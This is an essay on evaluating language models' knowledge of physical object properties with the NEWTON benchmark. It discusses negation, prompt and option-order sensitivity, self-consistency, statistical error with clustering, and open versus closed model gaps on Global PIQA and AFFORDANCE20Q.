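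Commercial models of 2026 have trouble with negation as well. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time. The share was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On questions about visible properties of objects in pictures, such as the colour of a shirt, these two models repeated their answers in about 26% to 43% of cases.

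Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. One would expect the reverse from a person, who should find it easiest to avoid "Madrid" when certain that Madrid is the capital. Negative wording might then lower accuracy most on explicit questions about the clearest physical facts. Flan-T5-Base fits this pattern, since its three largest gaps between "most" and "least" questions are on sharpness, softness and elasticity, the three attributes where it scores highest on "most" questions. This is weak support, though, because higher scores also leave more room for a drop.

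The 37% to 71% range is probably not a good forecast for NEWTON's negative questions. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably assume the "not" was a mistake, whereas "Which object is the least sharp?" is ordinary English with one right answer among four. The exact wording of a negative can also matter a lot. In tests by Hasan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 17.5% when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Many English speakers would also hear the second kind as an invitation to agree and answer "yes", so the answer key is debatable. NEWTON's flat statements, such as "A thumbtack is not sharp", don't have this ambiguity.

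Training can correct much of this problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, on negated versions of factual questions. The training required a larger shift away from the original answer when the model was more confident in it. On five other benchmarks, the model then changed its answer under negation in 85% of cases, up from 47%. Its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed (37.2% to 37.4%), so it had learned to respond to "not" without learning more facts.

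## How far do prompt wording, option order and sampling error move a score?

Rephrasing a question or reordering its options, unlike adding "least" or "not", keeps its meaning, so a model that knows the answer should give the same one. Yet even GPT-4 was sensitive to changes that keep the meaning. Its accuracy on NEWTON's four-choice questions fell by 21 points when Wang and colleagues put solved examples before the questions.

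### Five prompts for the same questions

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a sample of the explicit questions in three wordings, V1, V2 and V3, which they describe only as differing in word choice. They also took a majority vote over the three answers. For the last variant, they added instructions with eight solved questions that were not in the test.

| Prompt | GPT-4, True/False (%) | GPT-4, four-choice (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, True/False (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, four-choice (%) |
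|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 71.6 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| V2 | 71.5 | 66.4 | 59.9 | 46.2 |
| V3 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 52.9 |
| Majority vote of V1 to V3 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 48.9 |
| Eight solved examples | 80.8 | 58.2 | 64.2 | 44.7 |

V1 is probably the benchmark's usual wording, since its scores are within two points of the full-track scores. Taking a majority vote across the wordings helped GPT-4 little. V3 alone scored higher than the vote on True/False questions, and V1 alone scored higher on four-choice questions, where the two weaker wordings could outvote it.

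GPT-4 does better on four-choice questions than on True/False with all three plain prompt wordings, but worse with the solved examples. With V1, its chance-corrected score is 72% on four-choice questions and 43% on True/False. With the examples, it is 44% and 62%. The four-choice lead also varies among the plain wordings, from 29 points with V1 to 12 with V2 and 8 with V3. The full-track scores probably come from V1, the wording with the widest gap.

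GPT-4 had the same knowledge under both prompts, but on sharpness, the eight examples cut its four-choice score from 98.0% to 74.0% and raised its True/False score from 86.0% to 96.5%. On malleability, its four-choice score fell from 71.0% to 31.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop. If most of the examples were True/False questions, GPT-4 may have copied their style or answer letters, but that is a guess.

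GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 11 to 24 points with every prompt in both formats, so that ranking looks reliable. The ranking below GPT-4 is much less certain. Flan-T5-XL finished 3.5 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the full track, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's combined score moved by 8.5 points between V1 and V2. Wang and colleagues tried the variants only on the two GPT models.

Prompt wording can also change scores on individual properties while barely changing the average. GPT-4's True/False averages with V1 and V2 are almost identical, but V2 raised its brittleness score from 63.5% to 83.5% and lowered its sharpness score from 86.0% to 69.5%. V3 raised its brittleness score to 88.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better on brittleness with V2 and V3, as one would expect if those wordings replaced "brittle" with something closer to what the annotators were judging.

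Newer models that reason before answering seem much less sensitive to prompt wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three prompts: a bare one, a long one that told the model it was an expert tutor, and one that demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, which left almost no room for variation, but the scores of two small models, at around 60%, also varied by no more than 1.5 points.

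### Moving the right answer

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a simple case of position bias. Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model, was asked a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" listed as option A, it correctly chose A. When the testers moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, the model still chose A each time, giving the wrong answers "electrical", "solar" and "light". Testing only the original order would have suggested that the model knew radiators give off heat.

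The T5 models in PROST showed a similar bias. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used every ordering of the objects, so they could compare accuracy by the correct object's position in the sentence that introduced the question. T5 was right 52.4% of the time when the correct object came first and 1.9% when it came third. The average over the four positions is about 28%, which looks like guessing and hides how rarely T5 picked the third object. T5 saw no lettered options, so a preference for the letter A cannot be the cause.

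In NEWTON, Wang and colleagues grouped the questions by the position of the right answer and compared each model's scores at its best and worst positions. UnifiedQA had the smallest gap and Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL the largest. If the groups include True/False statements, the gap also reflects any bias towards "True", the first option in the prompts. The Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL replies printed in the paper lean heavily that way.

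In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested current models with the right answer to every MMLU question in position A, then B, C and D, and recorded the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

| Model | Answers directly (points) | With five solved examples (points) | Told to think step by step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
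| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model is the most biased, but Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-32B when answering directly, so size is only part of the explanation. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model here except GPT-5.2. The solved examples made Qwen3-1.7B far worse, and Li and colleagues suspect that an uneven spread of answer letters in the examples can add bias. NEWTON's eight examples could have biased GPT-4 in the same way. Comparing GPT-4's accuracy by answer position with and without the examples would show whether they did.

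A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same across option orders while many of its individual answers change. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave six current language models 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions in eight option orders. Each model's accuracy varied by 1.1 to 2.6 points. But when they reversed the order of the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers and gained 62. Across all eight orders, it kept 89% of the answers it had got right at first, and GLM-5.3-Flash kept 52%.

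Some of this is ordinary randomness, because a model may answer differently when asked the same thing twice. To check, Song and colleagues also asked each question eight times in its original order. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42% of the answers it had first got right, so shuffling explains only about 6 points of its loss. By contrast, twelve imitations of Jev, a model that picks from a supplied list instead of writing text, looked very reliable when the order stayed fixed, giving the same answer on at least 92% of questions. After shuffling, they lost between 23% and 64% of the answers they had first got right.

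Option order probably matters less for the easiest physical questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment with four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. GPT-4 scored 98.5% on sharpness, which is above that range, but its scores on the other seven attributes are within it.

### Do a model's answers agree with each other?

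A model that calls a thumbtack sharper than a baseball glove should also call the glove less sharp than the thumbtack. NEWTON doesn't report how often models pass this check. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to other relations, such as which of two historical figures was born first and which of two American cities lies further east.

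The researchers asked about every pair of items in both orders, so twenty historical figures made 190 pairs and 380 questions. Each answer became an arrow from the figure the model called earlier to the one it called later. They then put the figures in the order that the arrows suggested, counted the arrows that pointed backwards, and divided by 190. If a model says both that A came before B and that B came before A, one of the two arrows must point backwards whatever the order. Longer loops, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, also add to the score, so it is an upper limit on how often the model contradicts itself directly. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%.

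| Model | Artworks (%) | Ancient figures (%) | Recent figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 |

GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on at most 1% of pairs of recent figures and 14% of pairs of ancient ones, while the smaller models may have contradicted themselves on a quarter of pairs or more. Lin and colleagues read the replies and found several causes. One was that a model asked about A and B worked through B first, then swapped the names back in its final sentence without swapping "before" and "after". Models could make the same mistake with NEWTON's "more" and "less" statements.

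Training models on the facts did not stop them from giving contradictory answers. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the dates of artworks, which raised its accuracy on those dates from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency on the same artworks fell by only about one point. Qwen2 7B learned fewer dates and became less consistent. If physical attributes work the same way, a model could have learned how sharp each object is and still give contradictory comparisons. Dates have a definite order, though, and some pairs of objects don't, so a contradiction about two fairly smooth objects would be less serious.

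### How many questions does NEWTON really have?

The scores in the prompt experiment move in steps of half a point, so each is probably based on 200 questions per attribute and format. The standard error is the typical distance between a score on a sample and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For accuracy p on n independent questions it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

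when p is 75%. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 6 points. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is 4.3 points if they come from separate samples. It is less if both prompts used the same questions and tended to fail on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing question by question for this reason, and with a correlation of 0.5 the figure drops back to 3.1. The 20-point jump on brittleness is well beyond chance on either reckoning. A difference of 5 points on one attribute is not.

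Ku shows that prompt wording can appear to change a score when the sample is small. On a single law school test of 77 questions, a small model based on Llama scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, and a significance test gave p = 0.01. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

The formula treats every question as a separate piece of evidence, but NEWTON's questions share only 2,800 ratings of objects. If a model treats a wine glass as sturdy, it will probably fail most of the questions that depend on the wine glass, and a hundred such failures are evidence of one mistake. Statisticians call such groups clusters and correct for them with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

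$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

Here m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, from 0 to 1. Suppose 200 brittleness questions have right answers drawn from only 25 objects, which is about how many NEWTON may have at one end of that scale. Then m is 8. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, and the 200 questions carry about as much information as 65 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.1 points to 5.4. The value of ρ is invented, and it can't be estimated from NEWTON's published tables. In real data, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

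Resampling by object avoids having to choose ρ. For statements about a single object, the tester draws as many objects as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement. The tester then computes the score, counting each question as many times as its object was drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Song and colleagues do this with groups of related questions. A four-choice question contains four objects, so a tester can weight it by the product of the number of times each was drawn. Grouping questions only by the right answer is simpler but ignores errors from shared wrong options. Neither method works well with few objects. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about 50 clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard intervals for tests of fewer than a few hundred questions.

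### Significant and small

Wang and colleagues measure position bias with t-statistics, 15.0 for UnifiedQA and 170.1 for Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL. A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so it grows with the number of questions even if the difference stays the same. To estimate the size of the bias, the reader has to work backwards, assuming that the test compared two equal groups of independent questions and that each model's average over the two was close to its overall score.

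| Questions in each group | Gap implied by t = 15.0 | Gap implied by t = 170.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 points | 75 points |
| 80,000 (the whole benchmark) | 4 points | 38 points |

Both results have p < 0.0001, but a gap of 4 points is a minor problem, while a gap of 38 or more makes the model's score nearly meaningless. Accounting for clustering would lower both t-statistics, but the largest position bias in NEWTON is certainly real, because its t-statistic of 170.1 would still be above 40 even if the true standard error were four times as large.

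Correcting for clustering matters more for small differences. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of polarity for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose combined accuracy was 60.4% on positive questions and 61.3% on negative ones. With 40,000 questions on each side, that 0.9-point gap gives a t of 2.6. If clustering makes the standard error two and a half times as large, t falls to about 1, which is too small to be statistically significant. Clustering especially affects comparisons between "most" and "least" questions because their right answers are different objects. It has less effect on comparisons between answer positions, since the same object can appear in any position.

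Because a real difference can fail to reach significance, Ku also tested for equivalence, asking whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the data ruled this out in every comparison. For the two small models, no difference between prompts was significant on the larger set, but the data could not rule out a gap of more than 2 points.

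None of these intervals accounts for the choice of prompt. GPT-4's four-choice scores with prompts V1, V2 and V3 have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about six times the standard error that the simple formula gives for each score's 1,600 questions. Adding questions would shrink the standard error but not the spread between prompts. Messing (2026) reports the same problem in tests where one model grades another, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Standard errors that ignored the choice of grader and prompt were 53% to 70% too small, and the stated intervals became less reliable as the number of questions grew.

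### A protocol

A better explicit test could start from pairs of objects and ask four statements about each pair.

- A thumbtack is more sharp than a baseball glove. (True)
- A baseball glove is less sharp than a thumbtack. (True)
- A baseball glove is more sharp than a thumbtack. (False)
- A thumbtack is less sharp than a baseball glove. (False)

The four statements cover every combination of polarity and correct answer, so half the answers are "True" within each polarity. They also include the consistency check. A model earns credit for the pair only if it gets all four right. A model that always answers "True" or ignores the difference between "more" and "less" earns no credit, and one that guesses at random earns credit for about 6% of pairs.

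The rest of the procedure follows from the errors described above.

1. Use each object only once per attribute, with 100 pairs per attribute if there are enough rated objects. For brittleness there may be only about 25, and the remedy is to rate more fragile things, because writing more questions about the same 25 would add little.
2. Put each statement in three wordings, and print "True" before "False" in half the prompts. That makes 24 prompts per pair, or 19,200 for eight attributes, about an eighth of NEWTON's size.
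3. For four-choice questions, move the right answer through all four places and require the right choice each time. Ask both "most" and "least", with a suitable set of objects for each.
4. Repeat some prompts unchanged, as Song and colleagues did, to measure how much the answers vary without any change of order or wording.
5. Report ordinary accuracy for each cell of the table and each wording next to the strict score, with intervals from resampling by object.

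Under the strict score, a model that answers 99% of prompts correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would earn full credit on only 79% of pairs when all 24 versions count. Ordinary accuracy therefore has to appear beside the strict score, and the test needs a human score obtained under the same rule. A few dozen people who did not rate the objects could each answer a few hundred of the finished statements, with the four versions of a pair far apart. The researchers should score each person separately, because a majority vote would hide the careless mistakes that the strict rule counts against a model.

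## How large is the gap between open models and the strongest closed systems?

GPT-4 beat every open-weight model that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023. It led by 4.4 points on True/False statements, 12.6 on four-choice questions and 32.3 on implicit questions, where the model has to work out which attribute matters.

| Question type | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Best open-weight model (%) | GPT-4's lead (points) | Chance-corrected lead (points) |
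|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/False | 69.6 | 59.8 | 65.2 (Alpaca-LoRA-7B) | 4.4 | 9 |
| Four-choice | 78.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 (Flan-T5-XL) | 12.6 | 17 |
| Implicit, four options | 87.7 | 54.7 | 55.4 (UnifiedQA-V2-T5-Large) | 32.3 | 43 |

The best open-weight model is different in each row, which makes open models look a little stronger than any one of them was. Flan-T5-XL, the best of them on the explicit track overall, trailed GPT-4 by 6.7, 12.6 and 33.5 points. Alpaca's True/False score may also reflect answer bias more than knowledge.

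Not all closed models outperformed open ones in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, also closed, scored below the best open-weight model in every row, and on the whole explicit track it scored below the much smaller Flan-T5-XL. GPT-4 led its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 9.8, 16.7 and 33.0 points, which were larger leads than it had over the best open-weight model.

### What could explain GPT-4's lead?

Model size could explain part of the gap. In the Flan-T5 series, going from 780 million to 3 billion parameters added 11 points on four-choice questions. Another 11-point gain would have brought Flan-T5 to about 77%, close to GPT-4's 78.7%. Google had released an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it. Size can't explain the whole gap, though, since Alpaca and Dolly did worse overall than the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL despite being more than twice as large.

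The kind of tuning also matters. Flan-T5-Large and UnifiedQA-V2-T5-Large are both based on the large version of T5, which has about 780 million parameters. Flan-T5 was tuned on instructions for a wide range of tasks, and UnifiedQA on question-answering datasets. On four-choice questions they scored 54.9% and 54.8%, respectively. On True/False statements UnifiedQA scored 12.6 points higher, partly because Flan-T5-Large sometimes output neither "True" nor "False". On implicit questions UnifiedQA scored 9.2 points higher than Flan-T5-Large and slightly higher than Flan-T5-XL, which is about four times its size.

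*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, a 2026 comparison of 41 open-weight models on sorting users' requests by purpose, also reports that instruction tuning can matter more than a moderate increase in size within a model family. OpenAI did not release an untuned GPT-4, so outside researchers cannot check how much of its lead over open models came from tuning.

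Badly formatted replies probably account for most of Dolly's deficit at the bottom of NEWTON's table, but they explain the deficits near the top less well. All eight of Flan-T5-XL's printed replies to explicit questions give an option letter, so its 12.6-point deficit on four-choice questions needs another explanation.

The prompts may have suited some models better than others. Flan-T5-XL was tested with only one prompt, and GPT-4's four-choice accuracy varied so much between prompts that it could be anywhere from 13 points ahead of Flan-T5-XL to 8 points behind. Averaged over the three plain wordings, GPT-4 scored 73.2% on True/False and 72.2% on four-choice questions. That would put it 8 and 6 points ahead of the best open-weight scores, so its lead would no longer be larger on four-choice questions. This comparison is rough because the averages come from a sample of the questions and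 Flan-T5-XL might also have lost points under a different wording.

Each of these explanations has some evidence behind it, but the study can't divide the gap among them.

### The gap in 2026

Without a rerun of NEWTON's explicit track, the best recent evidence comes from a broader test. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends PIQA's two-solution format to 141 language varieties, and its 2026 version has two splits.

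For the non-parallel split, native speakers wrote questions directly in their own language, and the organisers selected 100 for each of 136 varieties. About 60% of the questions depend on local foods, customs or other cultural details. Most groups wrote every question by hand. Sixteen groups used a language model to draft some of theirs, and the two that reported how many drafts passed checking kept 14.6% and 22%.

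The parallel split has the same questions in every language. Two English speakers wrote 109 questions with four options each, 67 of them about the properties and interactions of objects. Google's Gemini models translated the questions into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. Some questions did not work in translation. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The final split has 103 questions.

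*Global PIQA* supports the two usual ways of reading a model's answer. The cloze method, meant for models without instruction tuning, compares the length-adjusted probabilities of the candidate solutions. The generation method prompts an instruction-tuned model to end its reply with "The best answer is:" and a letter, and a program looks for that phrase. The main results use the generation method, so a model can still lose marks for not following the format, as Dolly did in NEWTON.

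The best of the 139 open-weight models was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which scored 82.4% on the parallel split and 84.9% on the non-parallel one. The parallel score is more impressive because those questions have four options, while the non-parallel ones have two. After correcting for chance, the scores are 77% and 70%. Some closed systems scored above 90% on both splits. In informal checks of the non-parallel questions, covering 12 varieties, 15 people averaged 95% and none scored below 91%.

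Open-weight models improved steadily with size until about 30 to 40 billion parameters, and then the gains flattened. This may reflect the age of the models rather than a limit on what size can do, because the largest models in the test were mostly from older families. The test included Gemma 4 only up to 31 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 only up to 27 billion, while the models of around 70 billion included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A newer model of 70 billion parameters might well have scored higher.

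The gap is wider in languages with little training text. Gemma 4 31B averaged 91.0% on the parallel split in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. *Global PIQA* also lists the best score any system reached in each language, and these average about 99% for the high-resource group and 93% for the low-resource group. Gemma's shortfall therefore grows from about 8 points to about 18. Taking the best system separately for each language slightly exaggerates both shortfalls.

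Closed systems also do poorly in some languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them overall, answered every English question on the parallel split correctly but only 32% in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, where guessing would give 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99% in Finnish and 20% in Ekpeye.

Extra training on a language can help an open-weight model in that language. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) had eight open-weight models judge whether short stories were physically possible. In one impossible story, George puts a glass in the microwave and only then fills it with water. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 87.6% of the stories in Italian, 84.8% in standard Basque and 74.2% in Western Basque. Latxa 70B, which had extra training on Basque, scored 86.0%, 81.5% and 80.3%, so its accuracy fell much less on the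 dialect. Its advantage there may be partly artificial, because the researchers used a Latxa model to convert the stories into Western Basque.

These accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because about two-thirds of the stories are impossible and a model that always answered "implausible" would get 67%. When a model also had to find the conflicting sentences and name the physical state that made the story impossible, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 36.4% in Italian and 17.6% in Western Basque.

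### Why *Global PIQA* doesn't compare the two groups directly

*Global PIQA* charts the closed systems only as horizontal lines, a "skyline" above the open-weight models. This choice is based on Michaelov and colleagues' argument that a comparison is reliable only if researchers know what they are comparing.

A company can change or withdraw a closed system, and outside researchers also cannot tell which part of the system produced a result. The company's interface may combine a language model with a hidden system prompt, filters, web search or a reasoning process that the user never sees. A system with a calculator attached, for example, will do better at arithmetic than the model inside it. Michaelov and colleagues therefore accept closed models as evidence that some system can do a task, but hold that they support model comparisons only in principle.

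On that view, *Global PIQA* shows that a system can score above 90%, but not that closed language models know more about the physical world than open ones. Even so, the paper's discussion describes a gap and expresses hope that others will close it. I think both positions are defensible, because someone choosing a product needs only the scores, while the reason for the difference matters mainly to researchers.

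The test settings also differed. The closed systems ran with thinking on, so they could write out hidden reasoning before answering. Gemini and Claude had a budget of 1,024 tokens for this reasoning, and GPT-5.4 ran at its "medium" setting. The paper lists only sampling settings and a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply for the open-weight models.

Turning on thinking can raise a model's score by several points. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tests seven models with thinking on and off on a different task, labelling how scientific papers misrepresent the work they cite. Thinking raised the main score, micro-F1, which penalizes both missed and false labels, by 6.5 points on average. On an easier two-way version of the task, it raised a related score by only 1.4 points on average, and two models did slightly worse. Physical commonsense questions in English are probably closer to the easier version,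 but a gain of 6 points would close much of the gap between Gemma 4 31B and a closed system scoring 90%.

### Larger open-weight models

Gemma 4 31B was the best open-weight model tested in *Global PIQA*, but stronger ones existed. Because of hardware limits, the paper focused on models of up to 120 billion parameters that use their whole network for every token. This excluded the very large open-weight models, which are the closest rivals of the closed systems.

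Scores for newer models on the same benchmark are scattered. On LLM Stats' *Global PIQA* leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with 93.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 92.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, also closed, with 89.8%. The leaderboard's test is listed as covering 100 languages, so these scores may not match those for the 2026 version.

General tests suggest that the best open-weight models are months behind the strongest closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

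The gap may have shrunk further since then. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot's own benchmarks put its Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, the best closed model beat the best open-weight one by 0.44 points on micro-F1, but the order reversed on a score that weights each category equally. None of these results concern physical objects, but they make it unlikely that the gap on *Global PIQA* reflects a general limit of open-weight models.

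### Twenty questions about a hidden object

AFFORDANCE20Q, the guessing game by Jiang and colleagues, includes two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model under test asks yes/no questions about a hidden object to narrow down eight affordances. A second model, the Checker, rejects questions about what the object is used for, and a third, the Oracle, answers the rest from a written description. The 1,009 games cover 454 objects and 59 affordances.

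| Player | Weights | Games won (%) | Games won, leaving out those the Checker ended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 35.5 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 25.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 22.8 | 35.8 |
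| Nemotron-9B | Open | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| *People* | | 64.2 | |
| *A fixed list of 20 questions* | | 24.8 | |

The best closed model's win rate was 4.6 percentage points higher than the best open-weight model's. With about 1,000 games each, that difference is only slightly larger than chance could produce. As in NEWTON, the gap among open models is larger. Both DeepSeek models beat GPT-5, while the eight open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters won 23% of their games on average, about the same as the fixed list. The comparison slightly disadvantages the closed models, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025 and DeepSeek-V4 from 2026.

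Format failures also affected these results, and this time the most affected model was a closed one, GPT-5 mini. The Checker ended a game after rejecting three questions in a row, which happened in 36.4% of GPT-5 mini's games and 26.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's. Without those games, the two small models are less than 2 points apart.

Jiang and colleagues found that open-weight models often did better when an affordance depended on one property. For example, an object conducts heat if it is metal, which a couple of questions can establish. Closed models did better when an affordance depended on several properties, such as sinking, which depends on an object's material, whether it is hollow and whether it soaks up water. A table in the paper lists the five easiest and five hardest affordances for the top five models of each group. If an affordance is on only one group's list, the table gives the highest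 score the other group could have had.

| Affordance | Top five open-weight models (%) | Top five closed models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abrade a surface | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Store liquid | 70.4 | 61.7 |
| Transmit light | 65.7 | 60.0 or less |
| Conduct heat | 63.8 | 60.0 or less |
| Enclose a substance | 60.9 | 70.4 |
| Pierce through | 60.9 or less | 62.6 |
| Bounce back | 60.9 or less | 71.4 |
| Float on water | 8.7 | 7.8 |
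| Hold something between its parts | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Sink in water | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The printed scores support the first half of the finding better than the second. Open-weight models were clearly ahead on abrading, light and heat. On sinking, closed models won 7.0% of games and open-weight models 2.6%, both below the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight affordances at random. Each affordance also has only about 17 games, so a few odd objects could move any of these figures by several points.

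Small open-weight models trail closed ones partly because they lack knowledge that someone can supply. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write rules from databases of everyday facts, such as that a thing can pierce if it has a thin, pointed, rigid part, and added the matching rules to the prompt. The eight small models' average win rate rose from 23% to 32% of games, while the five closed models' fell from 36% to 35%. The rules covered only two-thirds of the games. When the right affordance had a rule, every model improved, by 17.7 points on average. When it had none, the rules lowered scores by 25 points because the models then favoured a wrong affordance that had one.

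## Do models use the same facts when the question does not name them?

NEWTON's implicit track uses the same object ratings in nine everyday scenarios, each with four objects to choose from. One scenario, shown here with invented options, is: "I have a robot which sorts objects by tossing them to bins. Which of rubber ball, wine glass, teacup, light bulb should I remove?"

The table gives the attributes that Wang and colleagues assign to the right answer in each scenario, and the accuracy of four models.

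| Scenario | The right answer is | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Flan-T5-XL (%) | UnifiedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of a backpack | Stiff, not brittle | 95.7 | 83.1 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Odd-shaped gap in a suitcase | Malleable, elastic | 92.5 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 70.9 |
| Something to put sandpaper on | Hard and rough on the surface | 100.0 | 77.8 | 96.9 | 83.4 |
| Opening plastic packaging | Sharp | 77.9 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
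| Cushioning fragile gifts | Soft, elastic | 75.2 | 38.4 | 30.1 | 33.8 |
| Hammering a nail | Hard on the surface, stiff, not brittle | 96.8 | 63.4 | 74.4 | 63.5 |
| Clearing a play table | Sharp | 91.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 | 39.5 |
| Robot that tosses objects | Elastic, not brittle | 50.8 | 64.1 | 72.9 | 68.5 |
| Covering a sharp furniture edge | Soft, elastic | 84.2 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 45.1 |
| *All nine* | | 87.7 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 55.4 |

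GPT-4's scores rose across the three tracks, even though Wang and colleagues describe the tracks as progressively challenging. It matched 57.1% of the ratings in the first track, and correctly answered 78.7% of the explicit four-choice questions and 87.7% of the implicit ones. Most other models did worse on the implicit questions than on the explicit four-choice ones. Flan-T5-XL fell from 66.1% to 54.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 62.0% to 54.7%, while UnifiedQA stayed at about 55%. The order of difficulty therefore differs between models.

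Part of GPT-4's gain may come from how the questions are built. In seven of the nine scenarios, the right answer has two or three attributes. If the program takes the wrong options from the opposite end of each scale, a model that is unsure whether an object is stiff can still choose it because it is hard to break. Surface smoothness, GPT-4's weakest attribute on explicit four-choice questions, appears in only one scenario, where it is paired with surface hardness.

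Two scenarios depend on sharpness alone, so they can be compared directly with the explicit question "Which object is the most sharp?" All three offer one sharp object and three blunt ones.

| Model | "Most sharp" (%) | Opening packaging (%) | Clearing a play table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.0 | 77.9 | 91.8 |
| Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL | 98.6 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 98.2 | 71.5 | 17.4 |
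| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 94.6 | 42.2 | 20.6 |
| UnifiedQA-V2-T5-Large | 85.1 | 66.0 | 39.5 |

Every model did worse when the question left out the word "sharp". On the play table, four of the six scored below the 25% expected from guessing, although all four named the sharpest object at least 94% of the time. They may not have connected sharpness with danger to children, or their answers may have reflected other reasons for clearing something away. In the paper's opening example, a parent might well clear away the pizza and the cake along with the scissors. An intermediate question, such as "Which of these could hurt a child?", would show where the models go wrong.

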